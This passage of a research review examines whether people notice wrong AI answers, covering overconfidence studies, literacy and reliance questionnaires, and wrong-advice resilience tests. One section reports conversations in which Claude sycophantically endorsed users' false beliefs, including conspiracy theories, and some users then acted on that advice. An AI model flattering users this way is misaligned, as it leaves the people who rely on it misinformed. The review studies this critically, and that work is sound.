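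If so, telling them how accurate ChatGPT is on such problems could improve their calibration. It wouldn't improve their metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. That sensitivity was weak, averaging 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Their confidence averaged 82.5 out of 100 on right answers and 77.0 on wrong ones. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished the two no better than chance, though with only 20 problems each, some of them were probably just unlucky.

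ChatGPT also changed how skill relates to self-knowledge. In the earlier research without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both sets of data to estimate how far people overrate themselves in general and how loosely their self-estimates follow their skill. The looseness measure should be about 1 if everyone shares the same upward bias, and higher if weak performers are especially bad at judging themselves. It was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it. The general bias was about twice as high with AI.

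The 110 lowest scorers overestimated their scores by 4.5 points on average, and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. In the model, a shared bias is enough to explain this difference. Koch suggests that the pattern flattened because AI lets weak and strong users produce similar work and draw similar confidence from it. The result removes one reason for strong users to think that their skill protects them from misjudging their AI-assisted work.

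Knowing about AI didn't seem to protect people either. Participants in the first study rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding didn't score any higher, and they overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). Those who claimed to be better at critically appraising AI were more confident in their answers (0.25), but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (0.03). So users who believe they evaluate AI critically may just be more confident in the answers they accept.

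In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls the result on AI literacy "very striking" and says that such literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. This goes further than the data, because a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation and the questionnaire measured only self-reported knowledge. The article also says that participants "all" overestimated their performance, but some estimated it accurately.

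### Beliefs about use and time saved

A user might be bad at spotting wrong answers but still know how much she uses AI and what she gets from it. This should be easier, since she can count her requests and time her work. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested people's beliefs about both in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which covers three studies with 2,691 people. The tasks were simple, such as naming an Olympic medalist or summarizing a paragraph, and took less than five minutes without help.

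In the first study, one group was asked whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and they chose AI 33% of the time. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it 47% of the time. The gap was widest on some of the easiest tasks. For five of them, including adding 27 and 56, about 2% of the first group said they would want AI, but 21% to 54% of those who did each task used it.

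In the second study, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their predictions for working alone were accurate (99 seconds, compared with an actual 94), but they expected to need only 43 seconds with AI, and the actual time was 86. They seem to have forgotten the time it takes to write a request and read the reply. On the easier tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

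Yu and colleagues did not measure any one person's error, because one group made the predictions and another did the tasks. The 14-point gap in AI use could mean that everyone underestimates a little, or that most people are accurate and a minority are badly wrong. The first study also asked people what they would prefer, which is not quite the same as what they expect to do. Someone may prefer to add two numbers herself and still use the chatbot when it is on the screen.

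In the third study, everyone first did two tasks, either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had used AI were also less likely to think the tasks would be faster without it. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people's beliefs about it less accurate. But those who worked alone had just seen how quickly they could do such tasks themselves. The groups may have differed because working alone corrected a mistake that both had started with, not because using AI misled anyone.

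In either case, the AI users hadn't learned from experience that the AI was slow. A person who always uses AI for a task has no recent memory of doing it alone to compare with. These participants lost only seconds through their error, and none of the three studies tested whether people notice wrong answers. But if people misjudge time, which they could measure with a watch, there is less reason to trust their impressions of how often they accept wrong answers, which they can't easily measure.

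### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Laboratory participants have little reason to care about a turtle or a logic puzzle. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from outside the laboratory, all held with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Other AI models rated each conversation for signs that Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

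In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,000, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and told it things like "you've opened my eyes". Some then confronted people they suspected or ended relationships. Most kept believing, and few expressed regret. In another 0.018%, users acted on Claude's advice in ways they later regretted, typically by sending a partner or relative a message it had written. These users often noticed that something had gone wrong, with typical reactions including "I should have listened to my own intuition".

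Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three harms, and in those where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. It was much lower in conversations where users had acted on advice and regretted it.

The contrast suggests that people notice bad advice when it leads to a visible bad result, such as an angry reply, but not when it only leaves them with a false belief. However, the method itself would produce some of this contrast. The raters often identified a regretted action by the user's expression of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs up. They identified a false belief by the user's acceptance of it, and a user who accepts what Claude says is usually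 satisfied. A user who realized a week later that Claude had misled her would rarely return to the same conversation to say so, so she would usually be counted as not having noticed.

The higher ratings for risky conversations are less affected by this problem, because the raters could identify a risk without any sign of how the user felt about it. The ratings are still imperfect evidence, because few users rate conversations and those who do may differ from the rest. A user might also give a thumbs up because Claude wrote a good letter, regardless of what it had said about her neighbors.

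When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so through sycophancy, agreeing too readily with what they already thought. It seldom invented facts. A user who has misread a colleague's email as hostile may ask whether she is right, and the assistant may agree. Experiments that give people wrong advice mostly miss this kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of self-reliance, for example, excludes every case in which the advice matches the person's first answer. But these errors may be the hardest to notice, because nothing in the reply conflicts with what the user believes.

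Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) of real conflicts between people, which found that talking to a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair the relationship. Someone in a quarrel would find this influence hard to notice. The assistant's agreement can feel like a neutral third party's judgment, but it is weak evidence that she is right because the assistant has heard only her side.

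### Why a wrong answer can feel right

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people feel sure of wrong answers from AI, including the fluency of the answers. When someone works out an answer herself, getting stuck is a sign that she may be wrong, but she gets no such sign from reading an assistant's clear paragraph. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants read explanations of different lengths from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which ones were right.

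People may also adopt the AI's confidence. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch also describes, participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that the AI displayed, and it stayed high after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The results from the logic problems fit this explanation too. Participants' estimates of their own scores were close to their estimates of ChatGPT's score, as if they had rated the AI first and then rated themselves slightly lower.

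*The explanation makes sense* (2026) measured people's confidence before and after they received advice on classifying news articles. Participants chose a label for each article, saw a language model's label, and chose again. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, and it rose whether or not the model's label matched the reference label, so the increase couldn't help them tell good advice from bad. The increase was modest, and some of the reference labels may have been debatable, since participants chose them only 47% of the time on their own.

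People may also mistake a good result for their own understanding. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Using an AI assistant could have the same effect. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, 31 participants described ChatGPT as a partner, using phrases like "we did this". They solved 13.1 problems on average but thought they had solved 18.2. This overestimate was larger than the average for the whole study, though 31 people are too few to prove much.

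Marcoccia and colleagues list three possible reasons why people stopped saying "I don't know": they trusted the AI, they thought they had less to lose by committing to an answer, or the fluent answer suppressed the doubt that would otherwise have made them pause. The experiments don't show which reason matters most, but the remedy depends on it. Someone who trusts the AI too much needs to see its error rate, but that may not be enough to make someone who no longer feels doubt stop and think when she sees a convincing answer.

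Fluent explanations can also help. Koch cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgment of their own abilities by showing where their reasoning differed from the AI's. If an assistant told the tenant "You read this clause as unconditional, but it refers to an exception in section 12", she would have something specific to look up, whereas confirming her reading at greater length would only make her surer of it.

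### Whether self-monitoring itself weakens

Some writers claim that regular use of AI gradually weakens people's ability to monitor their own thinking. If this were true, the longer people used an assistant, the less reliably they could judge their own resilience to overreliance, much as people who are short of sleep become worse at judging how impaired they are.

Evidence on whether users notice when AI has misled them is limited. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on such effects, only 21 of them about AI. These relied heavily on self-reports, which are a poor way to find out whether people have stopped noticing their own mistakes. Some of the theoretical papers argue that instant answers remove the difficulty that normally prompts people to reflect. The review looked only for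 harms and did not assess the quality of the studies, so it can show which harms researchers worry about but not how likely those harms are.

Koch argues that people who get used to working with AI lose the signals that would tell them how well they could do without it. He cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Students who practiced with a plain chatbot did 48% better than a control group during practice, but 17% worse on later tests without the chatbot. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided this harm. A student who judged her ability by her practice results could therefore be badly misled. But these results measure a loss of skill, and a student may be aware of that loss.

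Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to the claim that using AI leaves people worse at judging themselves afterwards, since people's confidence stayed high after the AI was gone. But Maier and colleagues found no significant difference in self-knowledge between people who had practiced fractions with an assistant and people who had practiced alone. Both experiments are too short to show much about months of use. For now, there is much better evidence that people misjudge answers while an AI is giving them than there is for this later effect.

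### How far the results apply to ordinary use

Marcoccia and colleagues needed an AI that was nearly always wrong. If it had usually been right, following it would have been sensible, and people would have lost nothing by giving its answer instead of saying "I don't know." Their results therefore don't show how often AI will mislead a user. Newer models than the one they used, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered most of the film questions correctly, although every model they tried failed on the hardest question.

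If an AI in an experiment gives only wrong answers and people accept 80% of them, they will be misled on 80 questions in 100. If an assistant in ordinary use is wrong 2% of the time and people still accept 80% of its wrong answers, they will be misled on 1.6 questions in 100. A news report that "people accept 80% of AI's mistakes" would be accurate in both cases, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI misleads people most of the time.

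The acceptance rate may not stay at 80% in ordinary use either. People could accept more wrong answers because they are less watchful than people in an experiment, or fewer because they often know something about the subject, can look things up, and will face the consequences. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

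Overconfidence depends even more on how good the AI is. The people who rated their confidence at 76 while getting 10% of the film questions right were overconfident by 66 points. With the same confidence and an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would be underconfident by 19 points. Likewise, if a newer model solved 19 of the 20 logic problems and people copied its answers, an estimate of 17 would be too low.

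People's confidence hardly falls when an answer is wrong, and this is the finding most likely to hold as AI improves. On the logic problems, confidence fell by 5.5 points out of 100. The errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted by the researchers, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use. However, ChatGPT got about a third of the problems wrong, and most users now see errors less often. Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right, and also found that people who consulted it when it was wrong became more confident but less accurate.

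Researchers measuring how often people notice errors in ordinary use would have to plant errors about as rarely as they naturally occur. Each person would then see few errors, so the study would need many people. If 1,000 people each read 50 answers and 2% of the answers were wrong, they would see about 1,000 wrong answers in total. That is enough to estimate the group's average detection rate, but not any one person's, because each person would have seen only about one wrong answer.

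## Whether questionnaires and knowledge tests identify resilient users

If scores on a questionnaire or quiz showed who accepts wrong AI answers, users could find out in minutes whether they were protected from overreliance. Testing people by planting rare errors in their everyday work would take months and still reveal little about any one person.

Verí reviewed 24 works published by August 2026 on measures of this kind. Some test what people know about AI, while others ask people to describe their skills, habits or feelings. The table lists some of the main measures. Internal consistency is how well a person's answers to different items agree, and its maximum is 1.

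| Instrument | What a respondent does | People tested | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLAT** | Answers 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI | 355 students | 0.80 |
| **AICOS** | Answers 51 scored questions about AI | 514 adults | 0.83 |
| **AICOS-S** | Answers 12 scored questions about AI | 2,131 adults | 0.71 |
| **Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale** | Rates 13 statements about her habits and thoughts | 1,341 people in all | 0.88 to 0.92 |
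| **GenAI Reliance Types Scale** | Rates 20 statements about how she writes with AI | 382 students | 0.74 to 0.88 for its parts |
| **Generative AI Dependency Scale** | Rates 11 statements about needing AI | 1,333 people in all | 0.92 to 0.93 |

High internal consistency doesn't show that a score means what its name suggests, since people can describe themselves consistently and still be wrong.

Verí also rated how fully 20 instruments cover reliance, meaning how people divide the thinking between themselves and the AI. The only one to get the top rating was a questionnaire that students fill in after solving problems with AI. No knowledge test got more than "partial", and AICOS got "none". No second rater checked these ratings, but if they are roughly right, a user could get full marks on every knowledge test in the review without anyone observing how she handles a wrong answer from an AI.

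### Self-rated and tested literacy

In mid-2024, 13 of the 16 published scales of AI literacy relied on people judging themselves. One is the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), in which respondents rate their AI literacy, their confidence in coping with problems, and how well they manage themselves when using AI. A high score means that respondents think they are good with AI, so researchers have to test them as well to find out whether they are right.

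Verí found three studies that gave people both a version of MAILS and a knowledge test. The correlation between the two scores was 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation is 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. If both scores follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one who rates herself higher has about a 52% chance of doing better on the test. At the top of the interval, her chance would be about 55%.

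The pooled correlation is less reliable than the number of participants suggests. All three studies come from one research program and use the same family of self-ratings, so the weak correlation could be specific to MAILS. The largest study supplies 77% of the weight, but its published figures are inconsistent. It reports a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11, whereas with 2,131 people the p-value should be about 0.02. A p-value of 0.11 would fit about 1,000 people, so the correlation may cover only part of the sample. Verí couldn't resolve the discrepancy and used the full sample size. Without that study, the pooled correlation is 0.107 and the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

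Still, no study in the review found a strong link between self-ratings and test scores. A fourth study compared four parts of a self-rating with three parts of a test among 288 teachers, and the 12 correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Poor tests are unlikely to be the reason, because scores on AICOS correlated 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test. A better explanation is that people may have been rating something the tests don't measure. For example, a designer who rates herself highly may be thinking of the images she makes with AI every day, and a quiz about how AI works wouldn't show how good she is at making them.

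This excuse doesn't help a user much if she is wondering about her own resilience. If her rating reflects how well she gets things done with AI, it is even less a measure of how she responds when the AI is wrong. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people who claimed to appraise AI critically were also no better at telling which of their answers were right.

### What knowing about AI is worth

Knowledge tests don't depend on a person's opinion of herself. In a hypothetical question, respondents choose among four explanations for why a chatbot can cite an article that doesn't exist. A respondent who thinks she understands chatbots but doesn't will probably pick a wrong one.

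The best evidence that such scores relate to performance in real work comes from the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT). Its developers gave 83 people the test, asked them to rate their own skill with ChatGPT, and then had them do tasks with generative AI. GLAT scores predicted task performance better than the self-ratings did. After the researchers adjusted for people's starting performance and their skill at reading charts, the link between self-rated skill and performance was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

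This is a reason to test people instead of asking them. But a person can do well by accepting every answer from an AI that is usually right, so good performance doesn't show how she would handle wrong ones.

Knowledge of AI could protect users in some cases. A user who knows that chatbots invent references may open the ones she gets, and if she knows that they often change their answers when challenged, she won't count asking "Are you sure?" as a check. But a nurse can understand exactly how a language model produces text and still not notice that it has given the wrong dose. To catch that error, she has to know the correct dose or look it up.

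Knowing more may also make people warier of AI answers in general, whether right or wrong. In a study of 800 adults in Israel, people who knew more about how to judge AI-generated information trusted generative AI less. They may be accepting fewer wrong answers, rejecting more right ones, or both, and a knowledge test can't show which.

The 12-question short form of AICOS, the AI Competency Objective Scale, can establish little about one person. Among the German-speaking adults used to set its norms, the median score was 8, a score of 4 marked roughly the bottom 15%, and a score of 11 marked the top 15%. These cutoffs imply a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. With a reliability of 0.71, that gives a 95% interval of about 3.6 points either side of a person's score. Someone who scores 8 could therefore belong almost anywhere between the two cutoffs.

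Tests that resemble a person's job may be more informative. In a US Navy robotics training program, a task that imitated the work was better than general tests at showing how well trainees could apply their knowledge of AI. Verí notes that this result comes from a preprint and a very specific setting.

### Describing one's own critical thinking

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, come closer to measuring resilience by asking people how they treat the AI's answers. They adapted 90 statements from older questionnaires on critical thinking and kept the 30 they judged best. Students then sorted these by topic, which eliminated three. 270 adults in the United States rated the remaining 27, and the researchers kept 13 that fell into three clear groups.

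Respondents rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are about verification, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". Four are about wanting to understand AI, such as "I try to understand why AI gives different answers". The last four are about responsible use, such as "I sometimes think about how using AI might affect the environment". The total score gives each group equal weight, so a third of it depends on thoughts about ethics and society that have no obvious connection with catching a wrong answer. The verification score is therefore more relevant to resilience than the total.

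People didn't seem to be answering just to look good. Among 290 AI users, total scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with a standard measure of the tendency to present oneself favorably. This is reassuring, although participants had nothing to gain or lose from their answers.

Lau and colleagues expected people who scored higher on the questionnaire to do better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. One of its questions is "A farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died. How many are left?" The tempting answer is 7, but the right one is 8. Among 376 adults, high scorers did no better, and if anything slightly worse. Lau and colleagues reply that many people have seen these puzzles before and that the puzzles partly measure general intelligence. That criticism is fair, but their prediction about something close to resilience still failed.

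The questionnaire did better in a task that looked more like ordinary AI use. In the last study, 191 adults judged 12 statements shown in a chatbot window, six true and six false. Some statements linked to a page containing the evidence. Others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. Participants marked each statement as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure.

For each extra point on the five-point scale, people's accuracy was 6.9 percentage points higher, or a little less than one more statement out of 12. The scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score has about a 58% chance of being more accurate. That is better than the 52% for self-rated literacy, but picking the higher scorer would still be wrong about four times in ten.

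It is also unclear why high scorers did better. They reported more checking, but the score accounted for only 2% of the variation in how much people said they checked. Each additional point on the scale was associated with an advantage of 10.3 points on statements without a useful link and 3.5 points on statements with one, though the latter wasn't significant. Lau and colleagues suggest that high scorers responded to the missing evidence by looking elsewhere, although they had been told in the instructions that they didn't need to. High scorers may also have already known more about the topics, which the study didn't measure.

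The scoring could also have helped them, because it counted "unsure" as a mistake. Someone who had no evidence and said she was unsure got the same score as someone who believed a false statement.

This task also differs from a test of resistance to wrong advice. The accuracy score combines true and false statements, so some people may have scored high partly because they were better at accepting true ones. Nobody recorded what people believed before they saw the chatbot's statements. And the instructions asked people to judge each statement, which an assistant doesn't ask users to do in ordinary use.

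### One person's score on the scale

Lau and colleagues tested whether scores stay the same over time by having 92 students in Singapore take the questionnaire twice, one week apart, and 122 other people take it twice, two weeks apart. The two scores correlated at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. Lau and colleagues conclude that critical thinking in AI use is a relatively stable trait and recommend the scale for studies of individual differences.

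That is reasonable for research, but these correlations leave a wide margin of error around any one score. Based on the standard error, the 95% interval extends about 1.1 standard deviations on either side at a reliability of 0.70, and about 1.2 at 0.65. If a user scores one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people, her interval runs from slightly below average to more than two standard deviations above it. After adjusting for regression to the mean, the best estimate is that she is higher than about 76% of people, but anything from 42% to 95% is plausible.

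All of this uncertainty is about how she describes her habits. Her accuracy is much more uncertain, because the score accounts for 6% of the variation in it, and these studies didn't test whether the score predicts resistance to wrong advice. Lau and colleagues suggest the scale might help to find people who need support, but they say its predictive validity in applied settings "has yet to be established".

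### Reliance style and the dependent writer

Hossain and Nawmi (2026) ask about overreliance more directly in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*. Their GenAI Reliance Types Scale describes four ways of working with AI. A student may plan her use and check the output (strategic), hand over small jobs such as rephrasing (instrumental), discuss her ideas with the AI (dialogic) or let it do most of the work (dependent). One statement on the dependent scale is "I rarely question the accuracy or reliability of suggestions provided by generative AI tools". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7.

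Few of the 382 American undergraduates described themselves as dependent on AI. They averaged 2.6 for dependent reliance and 5.1 for critically evaluating the AI's output, and only 17 scored highest on dependence. Overreliance may be rare among these students, but they also can't report overreliance they haven't noticed.

Interviews with 14 of the students point to the same difficulty. Seven said they had let AI do much of their work with little oversight, and all seven described this as something they used to do. One had used AI for almost all her assignments until she realized she wasn't learning anything. These students may have changed, but Hossain and Nawmi also consider that students may be reluctant to admit what they still do. A third possibility is that people recognize overreliance mainly in hindsight, in which case a questionnaire about the present will miss much of it.

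Students who reported more dependent reliance, meaning they accepted AI output by default, also tended to be more confident in their AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.64). Hossain and Nawmi predicted this because the confidence question was about what students felt they could achieve with AI, not how well they write alone. Confidence therefore looks like a poor sign of protection. However, both measures come from the same survey, and students who use AI a lot may agree with more statements about it. The correlation also doesn't show that confidence causes dependence or that the dependent students wrote badly.

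Students' reports of checking are not much more help. The scores for critical evaluation and dependent reliance had a correlation of only −0.09, so one could infer almost nothing about a student's dependence score from her claim to verify facts. Hossain and Nawmi rightly take this as evidence that the two scales measure different things. Still, one might expect students who say they verify facts to be much less likely to say they rarely question the AI's accuracy. The correlation may be weak partly because students who hardly use AI have little reason to agree with either statement.

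Hou and colleagues at a university in Singapore developed the questionnaire that got Verí's top rating for reliance. Students fill it in straight after solving a problem with AI, which is an advantage because they describe what they have just done instead of what they usually do. The questionnaire separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. The researchers compared some answers with students' chat histories, but only for high scorers, so this check doesn't show whether the questionnaire can identify thoughtless users who call themselves cautious.

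### Trust and dependency

Trust questionnaires measure an attitude toward a system. The shortest one in Verí's review, S-TIAS, has three items. Its scores rose and fell when researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and the scores predicted whether people intended to rely on it, so the questionnaire is useful for comparing designs. But one trust score can't show whether a person's trust would fall if the system started making mistakes.

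Dependency differs from these measures because it concerns how people feel about doing without AI. The Generative AI Dependency Scale includes statements such as "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI". The article *Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency* reports six studies of the scale with 1,333 participants in the United States and Singapore. When people took it twice, their scores agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.87), so the interval around one person's score is about 0.7 standard deviations either way. The scale is therefore more consistent on retesting than the critical thinking scale.

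However, the dependency questionnaire measures something other than overreliance. A programmer who gets irritable when her assistant is down might still test every line it writes, while a colleague who uses it once a month and doesn't miss it might believe whatever it says. According to Verí, people with higher dependency scores did worse on tasks and in critical thinking. But when Lau and colleagues gave people questionnaires on both dependency and critical thinking in AI use, the scores had no correlation in one sample (−0.01) and a small positive one in another (0.19). Depending on AI and thinking critically about it don't seem to be opposites.

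*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) describes a newer scale that divides dependency into two kinds. Instrumental dependency is how much people integrate a language model into their thinking and decisions, and relational dependency is how much they experience it as a companion. The instrumental score is closer to a measure of overreliance, but it doesn't separate decisions in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong.

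### What the scores can be used for

These instruments are most useful for studying groups, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out in an average. When researchers compare two groups of 200 people, the difference between the group averages has a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for one person's score on the critical thinking scale. The groups also have to understand the questions in the same way. Lau and colleagues found that men and women did. Hossain and Nawmi found the same, both for men and women and for students grouped by whether their parents had been to college and by whether they studied science. In the thesis *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, Goh (2025) also presents the dependency scale as a foundation for future research.

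Questionnaires and knowledge tests can also help decide what training to offer. If most of a hospital's staff know little about how chatbots fail, a knowledge test will show it. If they know about the failures but say they seldom check chatbots' answers, they need something other than a lecture on how chatbots work. A wrong result does little harm here, since at worst someone takes an unnecessary course. To find out whether the course worked, the hospital should have staff check some real answers, because a course on verification may teach them to say that they verify without changing what they do.

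Exempting an individual from checks is much riskier, and none of these scores justifies it. If the hospital exempted the quarter of its staff who scored highest on the critical thinking scale, and the scores predicted accuracy as well as they did in the fact-checking task, about 37% of those exempted would be less accurate than the typical member of staff. The exemption would also give everyone a reason to choose "strongly agree" even when they don't. Knowledge tests are harder to fake, but people can memorize the answers or, if they take the test at home, ask a chatbot.

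Combining the instruments might help. Verí proposes a series that starts with a knowledge test and ends with a realistic task, in which a good result on one part can't make up for failing another. A nurse who got full marks on the knowledge test but accepted a false claim in the task would not pass. As Verí says, nobody has yet tested this combination.

A user who takes one of these questionnaires on her own can learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If she reads "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" and realizes that she doesn't, she has a good reason to start, whereas strongly agreeing only records what she already believed about herself.

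## Whether tests with deliberately wrong advice identify resilient users

A tester can learn more about whether a nurse checks what an AI tells her by giving her a wrong answer and watching what she does than by asking her in a questionnaire. In a wrong-advice test, she answers a question, sees advice that is sometimes wrong, and answers again, so the tester can tell whether the advice changed her mind.

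Researchers usually run these experiments to compare groups of people or versions of an AI system. Liu proposes using them to measure how well people maintain their performance when the advice is wrong, and calls this the Resilience Stress Test. Liu tried it on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total. The studies covered chess, art, dermatology, trip planning and a logic tutorial.

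### Scoring one user

Liu takes the trials on which the advice was wrong and calculates three figures for each person:

- B⁻ (baseline) = the share of her first answers that were right.
- CP⁻ (challenged performance) = the share of her final answers that were right.
- Δ⁻ (change) = CP⁻ − B⁻.

Suppose a user gets wrong advice on 20 two-choice questions. She is right on 12 at first, but gives up 4 of those answers after seeing the advice. Her baseline is 60%, her challenged performance is 40%, and her change is −20 points. Her relative self-reliance, the share of right answers she kept, is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

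A second user is right on only 6 of the 20 at first and keeps all 6. His challenged performance is 30%, but his change is zero and his relative self-reliance is 100%. A hospital that wants the fewest wrong decisions should prefer the first user, even though only the second resisted the AI every time. The change score can also make people who know little look resilient, because they have few right answers to lose. The second user could have lost at most 30 points, while the first could have lost 60.

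### When a good assistant turns bad

Liu has another set of measures for an assistant that gets worse and stays worse. They compare a person's performance in each later period with her performance before the change:

- Relative performance = performance in a period ÷ performance before the change.
- Functional resilience = 1 − the average shortfall of relative performance below 1.

Chong and colleagues' chess study, which had 100 participants and 30 trials, is an example. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. This group's final choices were right 69.6% of the time in trials 11 to 20, 20.8% in trials 21 to 25, and 32.8% in trials 26 to 30. Relative to trials 11 to 20, their performance was therefore 30% and then 47%, so the average shortfall was about 61.5% and functional resilience was 0.385. Their answers before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop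 in accuracy, so the later chess positions probably weren't much harder.

A problem with this score is that its baseline is people's accuracy with a good assistant. A player might be right 35% of the time alone and 70% with good advice. If she notices immediately when the advice turns bad and ignores it, she returns to 35%. Her functional resilience is then 0.5, although the bad advice never misled her. Another player who ignores the AI throughout stays at 35% and gets a perfect 1. Liu's protocol also allows a baseline without AI, which would avoid this problem. In the experiment, many people probably kept following the bad advice, since they were right about as often as the AI was.

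Liu also counted how many people recovered, meaning they returned to at least 90% of their own baseline in the last five trials. Of the 48 people with a high enough baseline to score, four (8.3%) recovered, but they may not all be resilient. Someone with a baseline of 70% needs only four right answers out of five to count as recovered. If all 48 had that baseline and a true accuracy of 33% in the last five trials, about two of them would recover by luck. The experiment is good evidence that people as a group adapt slowly to a failing assistant, but it can't show which of the four had really adapted.

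### Resisting bad advice and refusing good advice

In both the art and dermatology studies, participants each made 24 judgments and received wrong advice on five. The dermatology participants had worked in the field for 15.5 years on average.

| | Art (244 people) | Dermatology (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first, on wrong-advice trials** | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| **Right after the wrong advice** | 34.0% | 43.9% |
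| **Right first answers kept after wrong advice** | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| **Wrong first answers corrected after right advice** | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17 points among the people judging art and by only 7 among the dermatologists. The dermatologists look more resilient, and their experience may have helped, but they also rejected nearly all the good advice that contradicted them. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice 15% of the time and corrected a wrong answer after right advice 10% of the time. In art, the figures were 33% and 31%. Neither group seems to have been able to tell good advice from bad, although the comparison is rough because the good and bad advice concerned different cases.

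The same problem appears when Liu compares individuals. In art, people who were more accurate after wrong advice were less accurate on the 19 trials with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). For the change score, the correlation was −0.61. An employer who picked the people who best resisted wrong advice would therefore have picked many who also resist good advice. The correlations in dermatology were weaker.

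The method almost guarantees some correlation of this kind, because someone who hates changing her mind will resist good and bad advice alike. A tester could correct for this by subtracting the share of right answers a person abandons from the share of wrong answers she corrects. Someone who never changes her mind would score 0, and so would someone who always follows the AI. A user who corrects 70% of her mistakes and abandons 20% of her right answers would score 50. The average on this scale was about −3 in art and −5 in dermatology.

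Five wrong-advice trials are too few to score an individual reliably, but Liu's confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the change score's reliability. In art, the intervals imply that people's scores had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Chance alone would have produced about 17 if everyone had been equally likely to give in, so people did differ. The estimated reliability within a single session is about 0.6 for art and about 0.4 for dermatology.

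The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates how a test's reliability changes with its length, predicts that the art test would need about 30 wrong-advice trials to reach a reliability of 0.9, and the dermatology test about 60. Even then, some of the stable difference between people would come from how much they knew about art or skin disease, because people who know more start with more right answers that wrong advice could change.

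### Low skill that looks like low resistance

Liu's trip-planning example shows how looking only at final answers can mislead a tester. The 258 participants planned trips in six versions of the task, which differed in the complexity of the plans and the kind of uncertainty involved. After wrong advice, average accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across versions. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that complexity makes people vulnerable to bad advice.

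People in the versions with the worst final answers had also done badly before they saw any advice. Across all six versions, average accuracy fell only from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it. Once Liu adjusted for people's first answers, the link between complexity and final accuracy was no longer statistically significant. Someone who fails this test mostly needs to get better at planning trips, and training to resist the AI would help little.

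Employers who plant errors in their staff's AI tools would have the same difficulty. If an accountant passes on a wrong tax figure, she may have abandoned a correct figure of her own, or she may never have known the right one. To find out which, the employer would have to ask for her own figure before she sees the AI's, in at least some cases.

### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a version of this test that is closer to ordinary use because people could choose whether to ask the AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Most participants had a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

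In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Counting the puzzles on which they didn't consult it, people with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

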